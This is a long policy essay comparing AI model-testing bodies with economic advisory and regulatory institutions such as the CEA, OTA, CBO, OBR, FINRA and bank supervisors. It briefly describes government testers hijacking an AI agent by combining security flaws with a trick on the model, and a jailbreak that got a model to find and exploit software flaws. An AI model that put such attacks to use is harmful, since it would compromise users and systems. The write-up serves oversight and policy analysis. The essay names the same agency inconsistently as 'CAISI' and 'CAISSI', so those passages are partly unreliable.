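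Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, having promised to cut Congress's own spending. The OTA cost about $22 million a year, which would be well over $40 million at today's prices. Some Republicans also thought it leaned left, partly because its studies in the 1980s had been skeptical of Reagan's missile defense program. Others complained that its reports took a year or two and arrived after the votes they were meant to inform. The House voted in June to save some of its work, but the final bill paid only for closing it, and it shut in September. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, but in 1997 it removed the office from the list of those that were to share information with the CBO, according to the notes in govinfo.

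The CEA survived a similar threat to its funding in 1995. Porter and Hubbard credited its long life to its small size and lack of operational duties, and both probably helped it then. Closing a small office saves little money, and an office with no programs to take over has few rivals. But the OTA was also small by federal standards and ran no programs, so these traits can't be the whole explanation.

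The two offices differed more in who would want to keep them, which matters because an advisory office is safest when someone powerful regularly needs its work. Every President since Truman had used the CEA, some reluctantly, and former chairs from both parties defended it. The OTA had 535 potential clients in Congress, but most of them rarely dealt with it. The CBO cost more than the OTA and had often annoyed both parties, but it also survived 1995 because Congress needed someone's estimates to follow its own budget rules.

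### CAISSI's leadership and budget in 2026

CAISI has neither legal protection nor a client who relies on it every week. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days. Chris Fall, a former vice president of the research organization MITRE who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head alongside his main job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been meant as temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI still had no permanent director.

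Losing two directors in about four months is fast turnover, even by the standards of Argentina's central bank. Two departures are too few to establish a pattern, and if Fall was only filling in, his departure is weak evidence of political pressure. But the turnover still does damage, because a director who lasts three months can't protect the staff from the White House or persuade companies that an agreement will hold. Raman also has the rest of NIST to run.

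CAISI's budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The CEA has a smaller budget, but it doesn't have to pay for the computing power that testing requires. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, even though the center tests its models. That is better than lobbying against it, but a well-funded center could also benefit a large developer if passing its tests reassured customers and helped prevent stricter rules.

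Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story did not name. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. The Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

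Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The CEA's history gives this argument some support. Edwin Nourse kept his distance from Truman and had little influence, while Burns worked closely with Eisenhower and helped save the council. A center with $10 million and an acting director has little independence to lose, and a President who took an interest in its work could quickly do a lot for it.

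The CEA mainly gives private advice, while CAISSI's findings can affect how much customers trust a company's product, and the companies have allies in the White House. An informal reporting line makes the risk of political interference harder to manage because no document specifies who may request changes to a report, and members of Congress don't know whom to question. If the White House wants to work closely with CAISSI, a published order could at least name the office it reports to and give the testers the final say over their results.

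### UK AISI's legal footing

UK AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI. No statute established it, so a future prime minister could close it without a vote in Parliament.

In practice it has been much more secure. A Conservative government founded it and a Labour government kept it after the 2024 election, so both main parties have some stake in it. It has more money, and British departments usually get budgets for several years at a time, while American agencies have to wait for Congress every year. Ordinary British civil servants also have some protection, because the law requires departments to recruit them on merit and ministers do not normally hire or fire them personally. The civil service code requires them to be impartial but also to serve the government of the day, which can be awkward for someone whose test results embarrass the government.

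Britain already has a stronger model in the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair, so a chancellor who wanted to dismiss the chair over a forecast would have to explain why to members of other parties. The OBR started work in 2010 without a statute, as UK AISI did in 2023, but Parliament gave the OBR one within a year.

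## How analysis comes to affect decisions

Legal protection can keep analysts in their jobs, but it doesn't make anyone act on their findings. Government economists have changed decisions when a leader trusted them, when the rules forced officials to use their numbers, and when voters took their numbers seriously. AI evaluators have had some influence through trust, but the rules don't yet give them a fixed role.

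### Walter Heller and the 1964 tax cut

A CEA chair's only real power is persuasion, as an Obama-era chair told a successor in an open letter in the journal Democracy.

When John F. Kennedy became President in January 1961, unemployment was almost 7%, and he had committed to balancing the budget. Walter Heller, his CEA chair, thought people and businesses were spending too little to keep everyone employed. He wanted the government to cut taxes or spend more. Others blamed deeper faults in the economy and thought extra spending would only make them worse.

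Heller's side could put a number on the lost output. Arthur Okun, an economist on the CEA's staff, treated 4% unemployment as full employment and estimated:

potential output = actual output × (1 + 0.032 × (unemployment rate − 4))

Unemployment averaged 6.7% in 1961, so by this formula the economy could have produced nearly 9% more. A tax cut would help close the gap because people would spend part of the money, and those they paid would spend part of it in turn.

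Heller took nearly two years to persuade Kennedy to cut taxes. In the summer of 1961, Kennedy almost raised taxes to pay for a military buildup during the Berlin crisis, and Heller helped talk him out of it. The CEA also argued its case in public, before Congress's Joint Economic Committee and in its annual reports. Kennedy promised a tax cut in August 1962 and asked Congress for it the following January. After Kennedy's death, Lyndon Johnson held down spending to win over skeptical senators, and he signed the tax cut in February 1964. It lowered the top income tax rate from 91% to 70% and the bottom rate from 20% to 14%. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, Heller's council helped make the economic case for the cut but did not design its details.

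Unemployment fell from 5.4% when Johnson signed the tax cut to 4% at the end of 1965. Low interest rates and then spending on the Vietnam War also contributed to the fall.

In 1965 Heller's successor, Gardner Ackley, used much the same economics to give Johnson less pleasant advice, which was to raise taxes before inflation took hold. Johnson did not do so, and Congress did not pass a tax increase until June 1968, when inflation was already above 4%. A President who trusts an adviser will listen to bad news, but is still more likely to act on advice that voters will like.

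Trusted advisers can also stop bad ideas. Heller's CEA argued against a proposal to widen the Panama Canal with nuclear explosives. Timothy Taylor (Conversable Economist, 2016) points out that a White House can't dismiss such criticism as partisan when it comes from economists the President chose.

### Numbers that officials have to use

FOMC members receive the Federal Reserve staff's forecast before every interest-rate decision, whether or not they trust the staff. For many years the staff have also drafted alternative versions of the committee's statement, typically one with easier policy, one with tighter policy and one in between. Members discuss the economy, then the drafts, and then vote. Drafting the options gives the staff some influence over the choice, but they usually write the middle version with the chair's views in mind, which makes it hard to separate their influence from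 the chair's.

The President's budget has a similar fixed step, the CEA-led "Troika" forecast of growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. The Treasury uses it to estimate tax revenue, and the Office of Management and Budget uses it to estimate spending. The budget requires this forecast, but economists don't always choose the numbers in it. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump's transition team had told CEA staff which growth rates it wanted and asked them to fill in the rest of the forecast. Trump's first budget assumed that growth would rise to 3% a year, while the CBO expected about 1.9%.

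Estimates for Congress can have a more direct legal effect, as they did on the 2017 tax cuts. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Republicans had 52 seats, so they used reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority. Under its rules, any senator can object to a provision estimated to increase deficits after the period covered by the budget plan, usually ten years, and it takes 60 votes to override the objection. The Republicans' budget plan also capped the cost over those ten years at $1.5 trillion.

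The Congressional Budget Office has to use tax estimates from the Joint Committee on Taxation, another nonpartisan office in Congress. The committee's economists estimated that the final version of the 2017 tax bill would cost just under $1.5 trillion. To stay within budget limits, Republicans made most of the tax cuts for individuals expire after 2025. Because the budget rules made the estimates binding, the economists did not have to persuade anyone that deficits were bad.

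Politicians can also change the rules for calculating what a bill costs. When Republicans extended the tax cuts in 2025, Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate budget committee, decided that continuing an existing policy should count as costing nothing. By the usual method, the CBO estimated that the whole bill would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. By Graham's method, the bill would reduce deficits by several hundred billion dollars. The CBO published both figures, and the Senate used the second.

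### The Dutch costing of election manifestos

Since 1986, Dutch parties have changed their manifestos because of estimates by the CPB, the government's forecasting bureau, though no budget rule requires them to act on those estimates. The CPB assessed the plans of the three largest parties that year, and ten parties took part in 2012.

A party first sends the CPB a list of measures detailed enough to cost. A promise to "cut bureaucracy" is too vague, because analysts need to know which budget the party would cut, by how much and when. The CPB asks questions and returns its first results in confidence, and the party can then revise its measures. Shortly before the election, the CPB publishes the results for all participating parties together, including the effects on the budget, employment and household incomes.

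Parties use the confidential round to replace vague savings with specific ones and to drop promises that turn out to cost too much. Critics complain that parties also add measures because they score well in the CPB's models. Cutting unemployment benefits, for example, tends to raise estimated employment, while spending on schools has long counted mainly as a cost because its benefits come late and are hard to estimate.

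The CPB's authority depends on voters caring about its numbers. In 2023 Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom did not submit its manifesto to the CPB but still won the most seats. It formed a government with three other parties, only one of which had submitted its manifesto.

### How much an adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) models how much more a decision-maker, such as a President, can learn from an adviser who shares their goals than from one who doesn't.

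Suppose a President has to choose the size of a tax cut, from $0 to $20 billion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best size for the President is θ, and every value is equally likely. The adviser knows θ but can't prove it. The President chooses *y* and wants to minimize (*y* − θ)². The adviser wants to minimize (*y* − θ − *b*)², so the adviser's ideal tax cut is larger than the President's by *b*, the preference gap. If *b* is 0.05, the adviser wants $1 billion more than is best for the President.

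Suppose an adviser wants a larger tax cut than the President does. If the President believed exact figures, the adviser would add $1 billion to each one. The President would learn to subtract it, the adviser would add more, and exact figures would become useless. Broad categories can still work, because an adviser who says "large" when the truth is "medium" may get a tax cut far bigger than even the adviser wants.

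Suppose, then, that the adviser reveals only which of *N* ranges contains θ, and the President picks the middle of that range. The adviser will be honest only if, at the border between two ranges, both of the President's possible choices are equally far from the adviser's ideal. This requires each range to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Together these extra lengths come to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and they have to fit on a scale of length 1 with some room left for the shortest range. The largest possible number of messages is therefore the largest whole *N* for which:

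2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

| Preference gap, *b* | Most messages the adviser can credibly send | President's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

With a gap of 0.05, the adviser can say "small" for anything up to $2.7 billion, "medium" up to $9.3 billion, and "large" above that. The President responds with $1.3 billion, $6 billion or $14.7 billion. With a gap of 0.25, the adviser would send the same message whatever the truth was, so the President learns nothing.

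This is a good argument for letting Presidents choose their own advisers. But CEA chairs also address Congress and the public, whose goals may be very different. If the gap in goals is zero with the President and 0.25 with Congress, the adviser can give the President an exact figure in private, while Congress learns nothing from the adviser's public statements. Congress may find an independent body more believable, but a President who doesn't share that body's goals may find it less useful.

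The letter in Democracy describes how the former chair's CEA tried to do unbiased research for decision-makers but did not publish a report if the evidence went against the administration's policy. A friend noticed that the council had never defended one particular policy in its publications. A careful outsider can sometimes learn from such an omission, but most people won't notice it.

The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model speaks only once, but real advisers speak repeatedly and so develop reputations. An economist who exaggerates every year will eventually lose the President's trust, and perhaps the respect of other economists. Real advisers can also produce evidence. If a tester has a transcript in which an AI model writes a working attack, a minister's experts can check it, and the tester's preferences matter much less. But no transcript can prove that an AI model is safe, so the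 minister's trust in the tester matters more when the tester reports good results.

Hearing from rival advisers also helps leaders judge the advice they get. Kennedy heard both Walter Heller, who chaired his Council of Economic Advisers, and Heller's opponents, and could ask each side where the other's case was weak. If two advisers with opposite biases agree, they are probably right. Ministers responsible for AI rarely have this advantage, since a company and an evaluation body may disagree about a model that no other expert has seen.

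### The categories officials think in

Economists can affect policy even when nobody asks for their advice. In *Do Economists Make Policies?* (2014), the sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman argue that economists' influence comes partly from their professional authority and government positions, and partly from the spread of economic ideas among other officials. Direct advice matters most when a problem is new or technical and politicians haven't yet taken sides. Economic concepts and tools, such as GDP and cost-benefit analysis, can shape decisions long after the economists have left.

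Okun's formula, for example, changed how officials could judge a deficit. Those who worried about a balanced budget had asked whether the government was spending more than it collected. With the formula, they could also ask whether the economy was producing as much as it could, which made a deficit easier to defend.

The objection is that economists can settle political questions without anyone voting on them. Choosing 4% unemployment as full employment requires judging how much inflation is worth accepting to give more people work. The discussion may also leave out things that are hard to count. Berman argued in a later book, *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022), that the spread of economic reasoning in Washington made it harder for politicians to defend policies on grounds such as rights or equality.

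Defenders can reply that elected politicians still make the decisions. Congress debated Kennedy's tax cut for more than a year and rewrote much of it. Without official estimates, politicians would use more numbers from lobbyists. This is a good reply when the assumptions are public and politicians can change them, as Graham did. It is weaker when officials have used a measure for so long that they forget it reflects a choice.

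AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide what to test. Governments now mostly test for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. A minister who reads that a model has passed may conclude that it is safe, although the testers never examined whether it discriminates against job applicants. Someone has to decide which harms matter most, but a list of tests can make that decision look purely technical.

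### AI models and safeguards that governments changed

The best evidence that government testers have improved a safeguard comes from 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that the American body, now CAISI, had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The testers could take over the agent about half the time by combining these flaws with a trick on the model itself. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. It also said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to changes. Anthropic described similar fixes.

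These accounts come from the companies, but they are specific and somewhat embarrassing, which makes them fairly believable. They don't show how often companies ignored a finding, because companies have little reason to publicize that.

Evidence that government tests have changed release dates is weaker. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5 for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyberdefense partners. On June 12 the government used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. CAISI can't block a model itself, but this order from its parent, the Commerce Department, effectively withdrew both.

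A report from Amazon, rather than a government test, triggered the controls. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's tests showed that older and weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. By Anthropic's count, the classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On June 26, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

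The government changed a safeguard and kept Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks. It is less clear how much CAISSI's work contributed. Anthropic says that CAISSI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If so, its findings gave little support for the suspension. Outsiders cannot check this because CAISSI has not published its own account. Anthropic also said at the time that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

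Later that month, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 without a legal order. It had shown the government its plans for the model and what the model could do. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but objected to making it the default, arguing that it kept the best tools from users, including cyberdefenders. The administration reportedly approved customers case by case after two White House offices raised concerns (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, 2026). The general release followed on July 9.

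OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government caused the delay, but not that a government test led to it. In the company's own tests, the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The government has published no result of its own that would explain the request.

After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's safeguards. They propose to score each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. These criteria are sensible, and governments have no agreed scale. But if officials adopt this one, companies will have helped to define when the government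 should worry about their products. Anthropic would presumably give the Amazon technique a low score, since weaker models could do the same things.

### The voluntary process of August 2026

The June executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to turn such requests into a regular process, with up to 30 days of early access for the government, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). On August 4, officials reviewed the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it.

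In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) adds that the framework leaves out open-weight models for now. This gap is awkward because nobody can recall those models once they are released. Gao also reports that the White House had put no single department or official in charge, and that the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together.

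The White House kept the framework secret, so in August outsiders didn't know which models it covered, what score would cause concern or who the "trusted partners" were. The order lets officials classify the cyber test and its threshold, but it does not classify the framework itself (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

The word "voluntary" may also be misleading. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that companies can't really refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk. The June suspension supports Ji's view. Companies now know that if they turn down a request, the Commerce Department may issue an order. Government analysis can therefore have a large effect, but companies can't tell in advance which results will lead to action.

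In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball described this as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

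### What a bad result would trigger under three bills

Three bills before Congress in December 2026, none of which has become law, would give test results legal consequences. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | What a bad result could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | An order blocking the model, but there are no binding federal safety standards for it to fail |
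| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refusal of the approval that the model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | An order blocking release if the commerce secretary finds the model unacceptably dangerous |

The FRONTIER Act relies most on disclosure. As introduced in July, it would have required model cards, independent audits and incident reports from large developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The government could still block a model, but Hashim and colleagues judge the bill the least prescriptive of the three.

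Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which a model could not be released until an official approved it. Even a model with good results might be delayed if the regulator did not act. If the government had only a power to block, the model would be released unless an official acted in time.

Either system needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that pre-release testing would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with new models. An overworked licensing office could approve models without much testing, or delay safe ones for months. The institute thought government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five leading developers.

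The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would require models to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test them both before a company used them internally and before release. The testing center could also require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues point out is a very long wait in AI.

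Congress could also require a company to respond publicly to a bad result, without giving anyone the power to stop the release. The German government, for example, has to respond to its Council of Economic Experts within eight weeks. For AI, a response a week or two before release would be more useful. The company would have to explain why it was going ahead, and it would find it hard to claim ignorance if something went wrong. This requirement would suit uncertain findings better than a ban.

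### Candor when a test can stop a release

A company that asks testers for advice has good reason to show them its worst problems, because the testers may help fix them. If those problems could stop a release worth billions of dollars, the company has a reason to hide them. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the company knows the most about its AI model, and a veto widens the gap between what the company wants and what the government wants. Engineers would also be more careful about what they said to an evaluator in their office if evaluators could block a release.

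Outside researchers might become less candid too. Amazon's report on one technique led to the worldwide suspension of Fable 5. A researcher who finds a minor flaw may hesitate to report it if the likely result is a shutdown rather than a repair, and a competitor might be too eager to report one for the same reason.

A fixed limit also makes small differences in scores matter much more. Suppose a model fails if it solves 80 or more of 200 cyberattack tasks, and one model solves 43% of such tasks in the long run. It should fail, but it would pass about 18% of the time by luck. If the company could take three independent versions of the test and keep the best result, its chance of passing would rise to about 44%. Testers should therefore decide the number of attempts in advance and count all of them. They would still face pressure over borderline cases, such as whether an attack that almost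 worked counts as a success.

Keeping testing separate from the final decision would help, much as the Federal Reserve separates forecasting from setting interest rates. Its staff can give a gloomy forecast without raising rates themselves, and FOMC members can disagree with it and vote otherwise. The SAFE AI Act similarly has evaluators run the tests and the commerce secretary decide whether to block a release. The secretary should have to publish a reason for overruling the evaluators. Otherwise, people who want a particular decision will pressure the evaluators to change their report.

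Companies could also get a confidential first round, as Dutch parties do, and fix problems before the formal test. But they might train the model to pass instead of making it safer, so the formal test would need new tasks. A government that can veto a release can no longer rely on companies to volunteer their problems. It needs a legal right to the relevant records, with penalties for hiding them, as bank supervisors have.

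## Other proposed models for AI oversight

Bank supervision is one of several models that people have proposed for AI instead of an advisory staff like the economic bodies'. Others come from stockbroking, Cold War strategy and accounting. They differ mainly in who pays the experts, what the experts can see and who can overrule them:

| Model | Who pays | Who employs the experts | Access to AI models | Who can overrule them |
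|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded regulator | AI companies or their computing suppliers | A private nonprofit | Compulsory for all members | A federal agency, then the courts |
| Bank-style supervisor | The companies, through fees | The government | Almost everything, by law | The agency's head and usually the President |
| Endowed institute | Donors, once | The institute | None | Nobody, but nobody has to act on its work |
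| Accredited private evaluators | The companies, ideally through a shared fund | Private firms and nonprofits | Whatever the audit rules require | The accrediting body |

### A stockbrokers' regulator for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms have to join and fund it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

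*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for an AI version of FINRA. Thomas had first proposed one in April, and Google adopted the idea in June. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body with a board of independent technical experts. Under Google's proposal, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

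Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new body would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's version of the story, but officials had not decided how to fund it or what it would test. A private body was likely to appeal to this White House. Kevin Hassett had said in May that nobody there wanted a "giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (The Star, *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*, 2026).

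The best argument for the FINRA model is that a private body could pay market salaries. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. At that rate, the whole budget of the US testing center (CAISI when Thomas wrote, now CAISSI) would pay for ten people. Thomas would fund the private body through a charge on computing providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could cut off its funding.

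Thomas also tries to stop the companies from running the board. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three seats (FINRA's board has 12 independent members and 10 from industry). If the body failed to write a rule that its supervising agency had asked for, the agency could write one itself. Without that threat, the companies' best strategy would be to write one set of rules that met the law's minimum and write no more.

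Thomas argues that a private board is now better protected than a federal agency, because *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the President fire the heads of most agencies. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) doubts that the administration's version would avoid this problem, since it too would answer to an official the President can fire.

The history of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of public companies, supports Gadinis's doubt. The board is a private nonprofit funded by companies, but the SEC appoints and can remove its members. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, and in 2025 the SEC's new head asked the next permanent chair to leave. Both changes came within months of a new President taking office. Thomas would let only the AI board remove its own members, which would help, and the testers' jobs would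 be safer than at the US testing center. But a President could still use the supervising agency to veto candidates, reject the rules the testers enforce or hold up the budget.

### The brokers' record

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that self-regulation in finance came under more government control over time. In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chair, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" but hoped never to use it. In 1975, after the exchanges' self-regulation had left gaps, Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and discipline. More recently, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case.

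Cato expects the same drift in AI. If the government supervises a private regulator loosely, companies will exercise public power without answering to the public, and courts may object. If it supervises the regulator closely, the approvals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid will return. Cato would therefore create several smaller bodies. One for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks might answer to the health department. The US testing center would set minimum standards for all of them. Decisions to block a model would stay with a federal agency or take effect only after the agency reviewed them.

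The history is right, but it doesn't show that closer supervision was a mistake. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted prices for many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, both owned Nasdaq and was supposed to police it. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to police it, and the NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

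Christie and Schultz found the problem in ordinary price data. Outsiders have no comparable data on AI companies, so a lenient AI regulator could go unnoticed for much longer. Splitting up the regulator, as Cato suggests, would also make three or four offices compete for the few people who can test AI models.

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, are more concerned about funding. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid credit rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. A board with a majority of public members only partly solves this problem, because members' interests can shift over time. Unlike FINRA, whose examinations have never produced a national security secret, a body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies.

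The proposal would split the work three ways. Only funders outside the industry would pay to define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Each funding agreement would also guarantee access to models for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or access. This is a better safeguard than board seats alone, but it depends on finding money from outside the industry.

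### Where the plan stands

The White House plan appears to have stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body by late August, but that it went no further. In mid-September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy." It is unclear who would have supervised the body, since Bloomberg's sources said the SEC, while Gadinis wrote that it would report to a Treasury official.

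On September 29 Trump and the companies signed their voluntary commitment to outside audits instead. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time." On December 2, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. The administration has not announced an AI version of FINRA, and the main bills in Congress would put a regulator in the Commerce Department.

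### Supervision on the bank model

The largest American banks have government supervisors who study them all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important banks. The teams read daily, weekly and monthly reports and meet managers regularly. They mostly check whether the bank manages its risks well, but they look at the underlying data when an answer seems wrong. Supervisors can demand nearly any document, and the banks pay much of the cost through fees.

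An AI supervisor could work in much the same way. It would read the company's risk reports, sample the records of what its models did, and repeat any test with a surprising result. Unlike the assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, it would be there by law. Continuous supervision also suits AI because a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and a test just before launch would be too late to prevent that harm.

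This would be affordable because there are only about five leading developers. Teams of the same size would need 75 to 100 people in total, and even at $1 million per person they would cost at most $100 million a year. That is about 0.1% of the annualized revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July.

Bank supervision has a mixed record, and some of its worst failures had causes other than a lack of information. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 open warnings against it, about three times as many as for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that they had been slow to recognize how serious the problems were and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. A 2009 review by Columbia professor David Beim, requested by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that its supervision staff deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant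 to contradict their own bosses.

People who spend years inside a company may come to share its views, and outsiders can't easily tell because most findings are confidential. Some bank supervisors therefore move staff to a different bank every few years. They also examine one subject at several banks at once, which makes it easier to notice when one bank is worse than the others. Both methods would work for AI, but there are only a few companies to rotate staff between or compare.

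### An endowed institute

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) argues that governments lack the concepts to decide what to regulate. For example, different groups use "AI safety" to mean at least four things: making AI pursue its developers' intended goals, testing for dangerous abilities, making everyday products reliable, and designing institutions to oversee AI companies.

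Wallsten's model is RAND, a research organization that became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Over about fifteen years, its researchers and their associates developed much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, including "second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Governments later relied on these ideas when they negotiated arms control.

The AI institute would have about 14 resident scholars, a large program for visitors and a budget of $12 million a year. AI companies and foundations would give it an endowment of $250 million, without getting board seats, a veto or any way to take the money back. The institute would have to spend 4.8% of the endowment each year, so its investments would need to earn that much above inflation for the endowment to last indefinitely. This is possible, but it doesn't leave much room for bad years.

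The scholars would study how companies compete, which rules have worked in other industries, and, after an incident, what went wrong. They would also publish a yearly assessment of whether the companies' safety policies actually constrain them. They would not test models or see anything the companies keep private. Wallsten sees this as an advantage, because people who depend on a company for access have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

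Permanent funding would protect the institute from some common causes of closure. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, even though donors had supported it generously. Wallsten would place the new institute outside both government and universities, and preferably outside Washington.

RAND is a weaker precedent for working without access. Its main client was the Air Force, and it had plenty of secret information. Albert Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases, which led to much of the thinking about second strikes, used classified details. An AI institute that read only public documents would have missed, for example, what Anthropic's private report added about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lacking such information is a serious handicap for the yearly assessment of safety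 policies, though not for research on competition or the history of regulation.

Wallsten acknowledges RAND's other failings. Its analysts assumed that people behave rationally, which contributed to disastrous misjudgments in Vietnam, and they had great influence without democratic oversight. Nobody knows whether the same ideas would have emerged without RAND. Wallsten also proposes that the new institute's founders should redesign or close it if its research has not informed a single policy or company decision after five years. This test is necessary because, unlike the CEA or the CBO, the institute would have no client who had to read its work.

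### Accredited private evaluators

Governments could also leave testing to private organizations and check that they are competent and honest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to AI companies that opted in. Those companies would pay fees to support the auditors.

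A company that chooses its own auditor can shop around for a favorable result. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A company that quietly tries five auditors and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. If the clearinghouse assigns one auditor, the chance stays at 20%.

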